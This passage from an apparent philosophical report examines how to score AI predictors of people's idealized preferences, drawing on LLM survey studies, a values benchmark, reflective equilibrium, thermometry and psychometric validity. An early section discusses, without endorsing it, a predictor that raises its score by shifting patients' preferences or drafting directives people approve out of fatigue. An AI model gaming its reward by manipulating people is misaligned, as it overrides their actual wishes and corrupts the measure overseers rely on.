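One way to score a prediction is to ask patients who recover whether they approve, since they couldn't confirm it at the time. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, argues that this kind of target is dangerous. He compares a personalized predictor to the systems that recommend videos. Designers train those systems to make as many correct predictions as possible, and one way to predict people better is to make them more predictable. He cites research in which people came to prefer more extreme videos after a system had recommended milder ones. A system rewarded for patients' satisfaction or later approval might likewise score well by changing what they want.

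The argument needs qualifying when the patient is unconscious, because a prediction made in June cannot change what the teacher wanted in March. A system also can't gain from influencing answers unless it learns from them. Starke and Jox's model learned from answers already recorded in a survey, so it could not have influenced them.

A predictor can influence the answers it is scored against if people see its output before giving those answers. If the teacher recovers and her doctors tell her that a model trained on her emails predicted with high confidence that she would want the ventilator, she may find it easier to agree. The same could happen before anyone falls ill. Earp and colleagues report that other writers have suggested using a predictor to draft someone's advance directive, the document that records their wishes for later care, and letting them approve or correct it while they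 are still competent. The great advantage is that the person would have endorsed what the directive says. But if designers then rewarded the system for drafts that people left unchanged, it might learn to write drafts that sound reasonable enough for someone tired of filling in forms to approve.

Asking for people's answers before showing them the prediction gives some protection against circularity. Participants who used the GPT-4o agent chose first in each scenario, so its suggestion for that scenario couldn't affect their choice. But by the fourth scenario, they had seen three suggestions and had been able to revise the preferences they gave the agent, so earlier suggestions could have influenced later choices. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system under development that would learn what matters to a patient through a structured series of such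 scenarios. Its designers could measure any such influence by giving half the participants the scenarios without suggestions and comparing the two groups' later answers.

Later approval would still be a flawed test even if the system influenced no one, because only survivors can give it. Suppose a predictor recommends a ventilator for 100 patients, 50 of whom would have refused one beforehand. Forty recover well enough to answer, and 36 of them say they are glad they were ventilated. The predictor scores 90% on approval, although it was wrong about what half the patients wanted beforehand. The score leaves out the patients who spent their last weeks on a machine and died anyway, who were the most likely to have objected.

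### How often people match themselves

Another approach uses people's own later answers as a standard. Earp and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues (2024), who personalized a language model with interviews and had it predict people's attitudes and preferences. Earp and colleagues give the model's accuracy as about 85%, close to people's own consistency after two weeks. But Park and colleagues calculated the 85% by dividing the model's accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a ratio of 85% means that the model correctly predicted 68% of their answers.

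The ratio is fairer than a raw score in one respect, because a predictor can hardly be expected to match an answer that the person gave carelessly and would not repeat. But a predictor could score higher than people's own consistency, and a more recent study shows why.

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story covered a whole life, including the person's work, family, income and age at death, and the researchers varied some of these details at random. They gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs before publishing the human results, so the model could not have learned the results from the publication. The answer key for each pair was the choice of someone who had read that pair.

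Two people shown the same pair of stories chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched a person's choice more often, about 66% of the time when it answered at once and about 68% when it reasoned first. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their choice 74% of the time.

Abdel Haq and colleagues explain the 74% by assuming that people sometimes answer from a true preference and sometimes at random. If *p* is the chance of a random answer, the correlation between a person's first and second answers is (1 − *p*)². The correlation was 0.489, so *p* is about 0.30. On this assumption, a predictor that knew everyone's true preference would match 1 − *p*/2, or 85%, of their answers. It would do better than people's own second answers, because those also include random choices. Its score on Park and colleagues' ratio would be about 1.15.

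They also estimate that, without the random answers, about 80% of people would prefer the same story in a typical pair. GPT-5.4 picks the majority's preferred story an estimated 86% of the time when it answers immediately and 92% after reasoning, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the true rate could be 100% in either case.

The correct answers behind these last figures are what remains after a model of human answering removes the noise, rather than verdicts that anyone gave. The model treats every reversal as noise. A woman who preferred the life of a well-paid lawyer in March, visited her dying father, and preferred the life of a village music teacher in April counts as having answered at random at least once. Most reversals may be careless, but the calculation would give the same result if a third of them were the most thoughtful answers in the survey. A theory that values reflection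 would then give us reason to keep them.

### One survey, two rankings

The researchers also used the choices to estimate how much income people would give up for a longer life or an easier job, which gave them a second standard for scoring predictions from the same survey. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, its values for longevity and hardship at work were within 50% of the human ones. When it reasoned first, its values were off by between 50% and 150%, and for longevity the difference was too large to be explained by chance. Reasoning therefore made the model slightly better at predicting which life people would choose but worse at predicting the trade-offs implied by their choices.

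Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps the model notice a story's most striking features, while weighing income against years of life may depend more on feeling. Whatever the reason, anyone asking which version of the model better predicts human preferences has to specify which kind of preference they mean. The ranking of the invented predictors F and G reversed in the same way.

Scoring predictions against raw choices also gives credit for copying habits that few people would defend. People measurably favored the story they saw first. A predictor with the same bias would match more answers, though nobody believes that coming first makes a life better. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it had the opposite bias, about five times as strong.

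A bias like this one is easy to remove because everyone agrees it is a bias. The researchers could shuffle the stories and average the results. In other cases, they say they can't yet be certain whether the model recovers what people value or repeats systematic mistakes. They suggest testing it on problems where the best decision is known and people often go wrong. That would help show whether the model copies human errors in general, but not which life, a lawyer's or a music teacher's, a person would be mistaken to prefer.

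The study also doesn't support using GPT-5.4 for the retired teacher. When the researchers gave the model a person's age, gender and family situation, and even their answers to eight questions about work, risk and money, its results hardly improved. It seems to have learned what Americans typically prefer. Abdel Haq and colleagues don't claim that it can identify what a particular person wants.

### An answer key written in advance

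Researchers can also decide what the correct answers are before anyone makes a choice. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this to test whether language models learn people's values or only their surface preferences. In its example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and these doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that then recommended family doctors, whether or not they explained anything, would have learned the surface preference instead of the value.

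The benchmark reproduces this situation with invented users. A model might be given up to 40 choices in which a user always prefers an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The model must then predict the user's choice between a harm-avoiding tool that writes informally and a fair one that writes formally. Ashkinaze and colleagues score the harm-avoiding tool as correct because it has the value the user kept choosing. Across nine models, the average score was 0.30, where guessing would give 0.50. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

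The 40 choices support both answers equally well. The user might have cared about harm or about formal writing, and more examples of the same kind would never reveal which. If the researchers had scored the style as correct, the same responses would have earned an average of 0.70. The score of 0.30 looks like a failure only because of a prior view about what matters to people. Ashkinaze and colleagues openly base that view on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people simply want and what they want to want on reflection. They count the deep values as the latter, which is a theory of idealization in this report's terms.

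The assumption that people put deep values ahead of shallow preferences is plausible in many cases. Few people would accept a harmful tool because they liked its formal style. But the benchmark often contrasts two respectable values, such as avoiding harm and correcting past errors, and a user might have no strong preference between them. If he reads English with difficulty and always picks the tool with simpler sentences, he may be choosing on style alone. Human raters were good at telling the deep values from the shallow preferences, which supports the labels but doesn't show that people put the deep values first whenever the two conflict.

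This objection does not apply to one of the results. When Ashkinaze and colleagues explicitly told the models to go by the deep value, scores rose somewhat but stayed below 0.50. The instruction determines the correct answer, so showing that the models failed to follow it doesn't require a theory of what users really want.

To find out whether the models are wrong about people, researchers could replace the invented users with real ones, ask each person to make the 40 choices and then the test choices, and score the models against the results. Some people would probably follow the value and others the style, and a model that predicted style for the second group would be right. The researchers might then be tempted to ask people which choices they would stand by after thinking about it, and to count those answers instead. That would bring Frankfurt's view back into the answer key, though people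 would now have some say in how it applied to them.

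## The person's own choice of conditions, and reflective equilibrium

Researchers who ask people which of their choices they would stand by let those people help choose the qualifying conditions. One could go further and let each person choose all the conditions. This is attractive on the constitutive view, because if someone's good depends on their own concerns, it seems odd for a philosopher or a software company to decide when those concerns have authority. People already make such decisions, as when someone hands over their car keys before a party and tells the host to ignore any later request for them. If the widower had once told his daughter not to let him part with anything in the first year after a death, she would know which of his answers to follow.

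### Asking people which answer counts

This method can settle some disputes between the three-month and three-year answers. After the researchers corrected mistaken prices and bad forecasts, ten bereaved people still gave different answers at the two times. Suppose the researchers also ask these ten, both times, which answer should count. At three months, seven choose their current answer and three choose the one they will give later. At three years, nine choose their current answer and one chooses the earlier one.

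Suppose that, of ten people, three chose the later answer both times, one chose the earlier answer both times, and six trusted whichever answer they were giving when asked. The researchers have a good reason to follow the first four. To use the other six people's choices, the researchers would have to decide when to ask, which is the decision they hoped to leave to the participants.

Connie Rosati, in "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996), gives the person's own view a more careful role. She defends the idea that nothing can be good for someone unless they could care about it, and asks under what conditions they would have to care. On her *two-tier internalism*, a thing can be good for a person only if it meets two requirements. First, under some conditions C, the person would care about it for her actual self, while thinking of herself as about to return to her actual life. Second,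 if someone asked her in "ordinary optimal conditions", she would care about what she would want under C. Ordinary optimal conditions are, roughly, those in which she is awake, sober, thinking calmly and rationally, and not overlooking information she could easily get.

The second requirement prevents a theorist from giving authority to a self that the person has no reason to listen to. If C involved a month of hypnosis, most people thinking clearly in ordinary circumstances wouldn't care what they would want afterward.

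But Rosati chooses the ordinary optimal conditions for the person, and they include calm. A supporter of the three-month answers could object that this denies the grieving widower a say in which conditions count. Rosati could reply that people already use these standards when they think about any serious question. That is true of most questions, but people disagree about whether it is true of mourning. Her requirement may also be too permissive. When calm, the widower might care about both what he would want in three years and what he wanted in the week of the funeral, and her theory wouldn't tell his daughter which to prefer.

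### Three ways to specify a procedure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers three ways to specify the procedure that turns a person's muddled attitudes into an authoritative verdict. A theorist could specify it without reference to the person's attitudes, by their actual attitudes, or by the attitudes they would have once idealized. He finds problems with all three.

Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that makes no reference to the person's attitudes. It corrects mistakes about means and leaves nothing more to learn about the world. But knowing every fact would require a mind far larger than ours. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with machines whose point no human could understand. Carlsmith would agree with this being if he went through the process that created it, but it isn't clear that this gives him a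 reason to agree now. He makes the same point with an imaginary novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist can foresee exactly what she would think after reading it and still not know whether she would have learned something or merely changed.

Facts also don't determine how to settle a conflict between two things a person wants for their own sake. If the widower wants both to honour his wife and to start a new life, he could know everything about the piano and still be torn. A theorist can add conditions, such as empathy or a cool head, but then has to answer Enoch's question about each of them.

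If the person's actual attitudes determine the procedure, it is at least their own. But they may be as torn about which procedure to use as they are about the choice it is meant to settle. Attitudes about procedures are still attitudes, and it is hard to see why they should outrank the others. The widower, for example, may wish to keep the piano and also wish he were the sort of man who lets things go. And if his present view of the right procedure is final, he can never be wrong about it. But a man who trusts long reflection, and then learns that it would lead him to abandon his children, might sensibly conclude that he had trusted it too much.

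Telling the person to use the procedure he would choose if he were thinking better makes the choice depend on his idealized attitudes, so we still need to know what counts as thinking better. Similarly, telling a club that can't agree on a voting system to vote on the matter using the best system doesn't help, because the members would first have to agree on which system is best.

### A week with family and a week of study

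An invented case shows how letting a person choose the conditions can go wrong. A translator has to decide whether to take a two-year fellowship abroad. After a week at her sister's house, she would turn it down and say that she judges best after weeks like this, because solitude makes her forget how much other people matter to her. After a week alone in a library, she would accept and say that she judges best alone, because around family she wants whatever keeps everyone happy.

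Let *e*(*s*) be the state whose verdicts she would trust if someone asked her in state *s*. Then *e*(family) = family and *e*(study) = study. If we try to idealize her choice of conditions by repeatedly putting her in the state she trusts and asking again, she picks the state we started with every time, whether that was the family week or the library.

The result would be different if *e*(family) and *e*(study) were both study. Both starting points would then lead to the library, and we would have some reason to follow what she says there. If in each setting she trusted the other, the rounds would alternate forever.

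So it is useful to know which states a person endorses while in them. This test can exclude some states, such as a panic attack in which a man begs his wife not to take him at his word. But many states pass it. For example, someone who comes home from two weeks with a cult may be certain that he saw clearly for the first time there.

The translator could spend a week in each state before deciding, but she would have to be in one of them when she decides, and the more recent week might influence her more. One could also appoint checkers. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, with more copies to approve each step, but he always wants to ask why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

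He still sees some use in idealization. Hardly any plausible version of the translator would want to spend her life eating bricks, so it would be reasonable to call it a mistake if she took up the habit. Where the versions differ, he suggests that she treat them as advisers and accept that the choice between them is hers, and that by making it she partly creates the person whose values count. This is good advice for the translator but much less useful to someone scoring a predictor. If she settles the matter only by choosing, there may be no correct answer to predict until she does, and an unconscious patient can't choose at all.

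### Reflective equilibrium as a procedure

In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Nir Ben-Moshe discusses a similar regress for ideal observer theories and calls it the standards-for-standards challenge. To defend a standard on reflection, we seem to need a second standard to govern the reflection, and presumably a third for the second.

*Reflective equilibrium* avoids the regress by treating no standard as final. Nelson Goodman proposed the idea for logic in 1955. We change a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. John Rawls named the method and applied it to justice. Norman Daniels later defended a "wide" version, which also includes background theories, for instance about psychology or how societies work. Psychology can give someone a reason to doubt both their verdicts and a principle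 that fits them perfectly. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks it plausible that philosophers moved to the wide version to answer the complaint that the method merely conserves existing opinions.

Researchers could use it to choose qualifying conditions and a proxy as follows:

1. Start with some verdicts that you are confident about, a provisional theory of the qualifying conditions, a proxy, and relevant background theories.
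2. Score the proxy against the confident verdicts.
3. Where they conflict, revise whichever part is least credible.
4. Repeat until no part needs revising.

Suppose the researchers collect twenty cases in which the bereaved person, their relatives and outsiders are all sure what was best for the bereaved person. The researchers' provisional theory is that a verdict counts if the person is informed and calm. Their proxy is a questionnaire that people fill in after three years, and they exclude anyone who reports distress.

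In the first round, the questionnaire matches 14 of the 20 confident verdicts. In five of the six failures, the person had forgotten what the object was. One woman had agreed to sell a box of tapes because she had forgotten that her husband's voice was on them. The researchers could give up the verdict that she should have kept the tapes, but that verdict is hard to deny. They could change the theory, but it already requires information that she lacked. The questionnaire is the least credible part, so they replace it with an interview after one year, in which people handle the object and hear what it would cost to keep. They still leave out anyone in distress.

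In the second round, the interview matches 17 of the 20 verdicts. The interviewers excluded the other three people because they cried, and the theory requires calm. One was a widow who wanted to keep her husband's violin and play it at his grave every spring. She knew what it was worth and had accurately predicted how she would feel over the year. Since the interviewers followed the theory exactly, the researchers have to reconsider either the theory or three verdicts that everyone is sure of. They had required calm because, according to their background psychology, people in distress predict their own feelings badly, but these three had predicted theirs well. The researchers therefore change the theory to require an accurate forecast instead of calm.

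| | Theory of the qualifying conditions | Proxy | Confident verdicts matched (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Informed and calm | Questionnaire after three years | 14 |
| After the first round | Informed and calm | Interview after one year, leaving out people in distress | 17 |
| After the second round | Informed, with an accurate forecast | Interview after one year, leaving out people who forecast badly | 20 |

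The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers kept revising until all twenty cases fitted. They should collect new cases, with verdicts from people who have never heard of either theory. If the questionnaire matches 13 of the next 20 and the interview matches 18, the revisions have probably improved something.

The procedure isn't viciously circular, since the researchers initially favoured requiring calm and later dropped the requirement. But they could drop it only because they were sure about the case of the widow with the violin, and someone who was unsure about that case could reasonably have kept it.

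### How people improved thermometers without a standard

The history of the thermometer is probably the best model of how to improve a measure with no prior standard to check it against. In *Inventing Temperature*, Chang (2004) asks how scientists came to judge thermometers without relying circularly on thermometers. To read a temperature from the height of a mercury column, we need to know how mercury expands as it gets hotter. But to learn that, it seems we would have to compare the column's height with the true temperature, which we don't yet know. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws).

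The liquids also disagree. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, gives these readings for three thermometers whose makers marked 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted the earliest instruments because these mostly rose when things felt hotter. Later, they used the instruments to correct touch. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water, but a thermometer gives one reading. Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*, which The HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct it.

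In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers while assuming very little about how anything expands. He assumed that a body has only one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type should agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. He preferred air thermometers because they agreed much more closely, even when he varied the density of the air.

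The researchers similarly trusted the questionnaire at first, then used what they learned to replace it. They could also use Regnault's test by checking whether two interviewers get the same answer from the same person in the same week. An interview that failed this test would be a poor proxy on any theory.

The analogy can be taken further in two ways, depending on whether a person's good exists independently of their responses. If it does, the confident verdicts are like the freezing and boiling points of water. A proxy could then match every clear case and still be wrong about the others, just as the three thermometers in the table agree at both fixed points but differ by up to 24 degrees in between. Thermometry also had an advantage that ethics may lack. *My number 1 epistemology book recommendation*, a review of Chang's book, points out that most of the big regularities in heat already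 existed for researchers to find. Water boils at nearly the same temperature in Paris as in London, whereas bereaved people vary much more.

If there is no independent fact about what the person wants, the thermometer analogy still partly holds. NYU's notes list several attitudes to the disagreement between thermometers that use different liquids, and only the realist attitude requires a true temperature that one thermometer gets right. An operationalist thinks that each type of thermometer defines its own quantity. A more sophisticated kind of conventionalist chooses as the standard whichever instrument makes the laws of heat simplest. Scientists can make progress on any of these views, and according to NYU's *Study Questions for Chang (2004) Inventing Temperature*, Chang sees coherentism as a philosophy of progress rather than of justification. Researchers could similarly treat "what he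 wants at three months" and "what he wants at three years" as two quantities and get steadily better at measuring both.

But physicists can choose a convention without harming anyone, since they can convert a mercury reading of 50 into an alcohol reading of 44. Even if researchers could work out a widower's answer at three years from his answer at three months, his daughter would still have to keep the piano or sell it. Calm answers may obey simpler psychological laws, which would be a good reason for psychologists to study them but would not justify selling the widower's piano. On the constitutive view, then, the thermometer analogy has the same limit as the colour analogy.

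Temperatures that melt glass, which nobody can judge by touch, were among the hardest to measure. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics proposed other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to Chang, whom NYU's notes quote, the critics' standards were individually no better established than Wedgwood's, and "their main strength was in their agreement with each other". Verdicts under full information are also far beyond ordinary experience, but whether agreement among proxies for them would be equally strong evidence depends on why the proxies agree.

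### Coherent error

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that making judgements coherent gives us no reason to believe them unless some were already credible for a reason other than coherence. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) imagine someone who starts out sure that we are sometimes required to kill people at random. He could adjust his other opinions to fit this one without any error of method, and we still wouldn't think his conclusions reasonable.

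With idealized preferences, the errors can be subtler. Suppose the researchers collect their twenty cases in a village where everyone, including the widows, is sure that a widow is better off giving her husband's things to his brothers. A questionnaire that widows fill in at the brothers' kitchen table might match all twenty verdicts, and the procedure would then stop before anyone had revised anything.

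Wide reflective equilibrium helps somewhat. The researchers might learn that widows who move away soon stop sharing the villagers' belief, or that the belief is strongest in families where the brothers are poor. On the tracking view, either finding makes it less likely that the villagers hold the belief because it is true. The finding about widows is more ambiguous on the constitutive view, because a widow who moves to the city may have acquired new desires rather than discovered what she had wanted all along.

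Baumberger and Brun reply more directly that an equilibrium justifies nothing unless some of the initial commitments have credibility that doesn't come from coherence. Kelly and McGrath's killer presumably starts with no such commitments. This answers Brandt well, but the researchers then need to say what makes a verdict about someone's good credible. A widow's own experience is a plausible source. If she has lived both with her husband's things and without them, her view that she misses them deserves some trust before anyone checks whether it fits a theory. Her experience doesn't help with options she has never tried, and people most often ask for predictions about those.

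### One equilibrium or many?

People who start with different judgements might also reach different equilibria. Philosophers argued about this for decades without a precise model of the process. Beisbart, Betz and Brun built one in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), and Freivogel used it to run tens of thousands of simulations in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023).

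In the model, an agent has commitments, which are sentences it accepts, and a theory that is supposed to account for them. A computer adjusts the two in turn to increase

*Z* = 0.55*A* + 0.35*S* + 0.10*F*.

*A* measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments. *S* measures how systematic the theory is, so a theory with few principles and many consequences scores well. *F* measures how close the commitments are to those the agent started with.

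Freivogel illustrates this with three judgements. A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The principle that we must let five die if saving them requires killing one implies the judgements about the judge and the bridge but conflicts with the one about the bystander. With the weights above, the agent keeps the principle and decides that the bystander must not divert the trolley. Someone who put more weight on their initial judgements might keep the one about the bystander and look for another principle.

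The main simulations used seven sentences and their negations, with randomly generated arguments and starting points. Of 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to a full equilibrium, meaning one with the highest possible *Z*, in which the commitments are exactly what the theory implies. About 77% of these starting points led to only one full equilibrium. The rest led to several, because the computer sometimes chose at random between equally good adjustments.

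Two different starting points led to the same equilibrium less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point had exactly one full equilibrium, 27% had the same one. But the process brought agents closer. Freivogel counts two sets of commitments as compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. Among pairs that reached full equilibria, 7% were compatible at the start and 31% at the end.

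Freivogel also tested the charge that anything goes. In each of thirty further sets of arguments, he tried all 2,186 possible starting points. A median of 870 per set reached a full equilibrium, and the median number of different equilibria was only 22. Still, every sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium for its set of arguments, and so did its negation. He concludes that the method supports pluralism but not "anything goes" relativism.

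Other formal work is less encouraging. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a different model in which every agent always reaches an equilibrium, but found it "surprisingly difficult" for a community to settle on just a few equilibria. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a later report on variants of the model Freivogel used, concludes that the right variant depends on the context.

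Pluralism is a more serious problem in ethics than it is here. When two people reach different equilibria about trolley problems, at least one of them seems to be wrong, but two widowers who reach different equilibria about pianos may just be different men, and a predictor can be right about both. Pluralism becomes a problem here when one man has two starting points. The widower accepts different things at three months and at three years, and nothing in the simulations guarantees that reflection would lead him to the same answer from both. The 27% isn't an estimate of how often the answers would match, since Freivogel chose the starting points at random and a man usually agrees with his earlier self about most things.

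The amount of agreement also depends on the weights. Freivogel thinks agents move closer mainly because systematic theories score higher in the model. When he raised the weight on *S* to 0.55, 57% of pairs ended up compatible, compared with 23% when he lowered it to 0.10. But he also gave more weight to the starting commitments in the second run, which probably kept agents apart. In science, we may favour simple theories because they have often turned out to be true. Carlsmith asks why we should do the same with values if there is no independent truth about them. The widower might agree with his later self more often if both preferred simple principles, but he may not care whether his reasons for keeping a piano are simple.

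### Is reflective equilibrium itself a theory of idealization?

A critic can say that equilibrium is just another qualifying condition. Rawls starts only with "considered" judgements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as those we make in "circumstances appropriate for moral deliberation". He suggests setting aside judgements we make hesitantly, when we are upset or frightened, or when we stand to gain from the answer. If the researchers applied these exclusions to the bereaved, they would exclude the widow with the violin before the first round. They would also exclude nearly everyone's judgements about their own lives, because people always have something to gain or lose from those.

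Some philosophers would admit more judgements. David Lewis, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats intuitions simply as opinions, some held more firmly than others, and thinks a reasonable goal is to bring them all into equilibrium. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* also argues that there is no need to preselect considered judgements. Skipping preselection seems right for the researchers' purposes, because they can include the verdicts people give in grief and see whether those survive reflection.

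Reflective equilibrium doesn't make the process neutral, because somebody still has to do the adjusting. Ben-Moshe describes a similar adjustment in Adam Smith's account of how people learn to judge impartially. People discover that the neighbours who judge them are misinformed or have a stake in the matter, so they imagine a better-informed bystander with no stake in it. Smith thinks that people also become more impartial by repeatedly seeing themselves through the eyes of others, who feel their passions less strongly than they do. That is useful for settling disputes between neighbours. But a widower who learned to see his grief as his neighbours see it might find the piano easier to sell because he had taken on their weaker feelings, not because he understood his own better.

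The objection is much weaker against researchers who use reflective equilibrium to choose an answer key than against a theory that requires the widower to have reached reflective equilibrium himself. The researchers are already reasoning about which verdicts to count. Anyone who thinks they have chosen badly has to offer a counterexample or a better theory, which the researchers can consider in the next round. The researchers have no obvious alternative to this method except to stop giving reasons.

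The widower could instead keep the piano because he loves it, without any principle about keepsakes. If the researchers count only the wishes that fit a person's principles, they are relying on a theory that coherence gives a verdict authority, and they have to justify it, just as they had to justify requiring calm. They can test that theory in the same rounds as any other. They might meet a father who thinks keepsakes are sentimental rubbish but wants to keep his daughter's first shoes, and they would then have to give up the theory or explain why his wish shouldn't count.

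## Agreement among different proxies

Wedgwood's critics trusted their ways of measuring heat mainly because the results agreed. Researchers could likewise check whether different proxies for idealized preferences agree. On 70 of the hundred questions about bereaved people's possessions, the three-month and three-year answers are the same. Those 70 answers are acceptable both to someone who thinks calm makes a verdict authoritative and to someone who thinks fresh grief does. This is a serious reply to the circularity charge, because accepting answers that rival theories both support doesn't require assuming either one.

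The value of agreement depends partly on whether there is an independent fact to detect. On the tracking view, agreement can be evidence of such a fact. If a man wants to keep his wife's letters both while grieving and when calm, perhaps keeping them is good for him and he can see this in both states. On the constitutive view there is no such fact, but agreement can still make it unnecessary to choose between two theories of whose preferences have authority. Similarly, a couple who disagree about whether price or food matters more can still choose a restaurant if the cheapest one has the best food. Agreement between the proxies helps in this way only if one of the theories is right and each proxy matches what its own theory requires. If authority belongs instead to someone who has fully imagined both options, as Lewis thought, the two proxies could agree and both be wrong.

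### Testing for something nobody can observe

Psychologists have a similar difficulty with traits such as anxiety, because nobody has a separate record of how anxious people are. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to support a test when no criterion is good enough to check it against. The paper calls an attribute like anxiety a *construct*. A theory of anxiety links it to other attributes and to things people can observe, and these links form a *nomological network*. Researchers then check whether the test scores behave as the network predicts.

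In their example, scores on an imaginary test correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career plans, so the test probably doesn't measure academic ambition. No single result proves much, but together they make anxiety a good explanation of the scores.

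People can even come to trust a test more than the standard that first supported it. Psychologists originally valued Binet's intelligence scale because its results tended to match teachers' opinions. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would ask what was distorting the teachers' judgement.

Researchers could treat a widower's settled wish to keep the piano as a construct. They might predict that people with such a wish pay their storage bills, refuse good offers and regret selling if they do. An interview that identified people who behaved this way would have some construct validity, and researchers would not need to observe what anyone would decide under ideal conditions.

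But the predictions come from a theory, and Cronbach and Meehl point out that someone who rejects the theory "cannot accept the author's validation". Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. Similarly, a supporter of calm might expect a man's real wish to survive his grief, and count it in a proxy's favour if its answers last three years. A supporter of the three-month answers might expect the wish to fade as the man's attachment weakens, and would learn much less from the same result.

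Cronbach and Meehl also discuss a test that closely resembles the scoring of predictors. Many studies had defined empathy as the ability to guess how a briefly observed person would fill in a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge tended to see people in general, so they weren't evidence of skill at judging individuals. A predictor may likewise score well by relying on what most widowers want, without any information about this one.

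### When two measures agree for the wrong reason

*Convergent validity* is the support a measure gets from agreeing with different measures of the same thing. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) warn that two measures may agree only because they use the same method. They therefore recommend measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations.

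The table below shows part of an example taken from a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey. The two methods were ratings by other pupils and a word-association test. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely a measure agrees with itself.

| | Honesty (pupils) | School drive (pupils) | Honesty (word test) | School drive (word test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (pupils) | (0.80) | | | |
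| School drive (pupils) | 0.78 | (0.89) | | |
| Honesty (word test) | 0.12 | 0.08 | (0.38) | |
| School drive (word test) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 | (0.36) |

The two measures of honesty correlate only 0.12, and the two measures of school drive only 0.16, so convergent validity is very low. The pupils' ratings do even worse on *discriminant validity*, which requires that a measure not correlate too highly with measures of something else. Their ratings of honesty correlate almost as highly with their ratings of school drive (0.78) as with themselves (0.80). Perhaps the pupils mostly recorded whom they liked. If Kelley and Krey had called both ratings measures of good character, 0.78 would have looked like strong agreement.

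Researchers could use this design with bereaved people by asking each person about the piano and about moving house, in both a questionnaire and an interview. If the questionnaire answers about the piano correlated more strongly with the questionnaire answers about moving than with the interview answers about the piano, the questionnaire might mainly be measuring a general mood for change. That would be a good reason to distrust it under any theory of idealization.

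Campbell and Fiske say that what counts as the trait and what counts as interference from the method depends on what the tester wants to measure. The design doesn't determine this. Most testers treat a tendency to agree with every question as interference, but someone studying agreeableness wants to measure it. Similarly, a supporter of calm would treat the effect of grief on an answer as interference, while a supporter of the three-month answers would treat it as part of the wish. They could agree on every correlation in a table and still disagree about which ones showed validity.

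Campbell and Fiske arranged one set of 15 correlations in two ways and showed that the result depended on what they labeled a trait and what they labeled a method. The tests involved memory, comprehension and vocabulary, some with social and some with abstract content. When they treated the three tasks as methods of measuring social intelligence, they found no sign that it was a separate ability. When they treated the tasks as the traits and the content as the method, comprehension and vocabulary showed some validity.

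### Three proxies and a shared flaw

Agreement is most convincing when the methods are unlikely to go wrong together. Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, trace much of the work on this to a 1981 paper by the philosopher William Wimsatt, who called a result *robust* if several partly independent methods lead to it. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, sets out Wimsatt's argument that if *n* methods each go wrong independently with probability *p*, they all go wrong with probability *pⁿ*. Three independent methods that are each wrong 20% of the time would all be wrong only 0.8% of the time.

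Suppose researchers want to know whether a man would choose to sell under the right conditions, and at first consider yes and no equally likely. They have three independent proxies, each of which gives the correct answer 80% of the time, whichever answer that is. A yes from one proxy is four times as likely if the correct answer is yes (0.8) as if it is no (0.2). If all three give a yes, the odds that yes is correct become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%.

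Now suppose there is a 30% chance of a shared flaw that makes every proxy give a yes regardless. Perhaps an auction house paid for all three surveys and wrote the questions. The odds are then

(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8³) : (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2³) = 0.658 : 0.306,

or about 2.2 to 1. The probability that the correct answer is yes falls to about 68%. Adding more proxies with the same possible flaw makes things worse.

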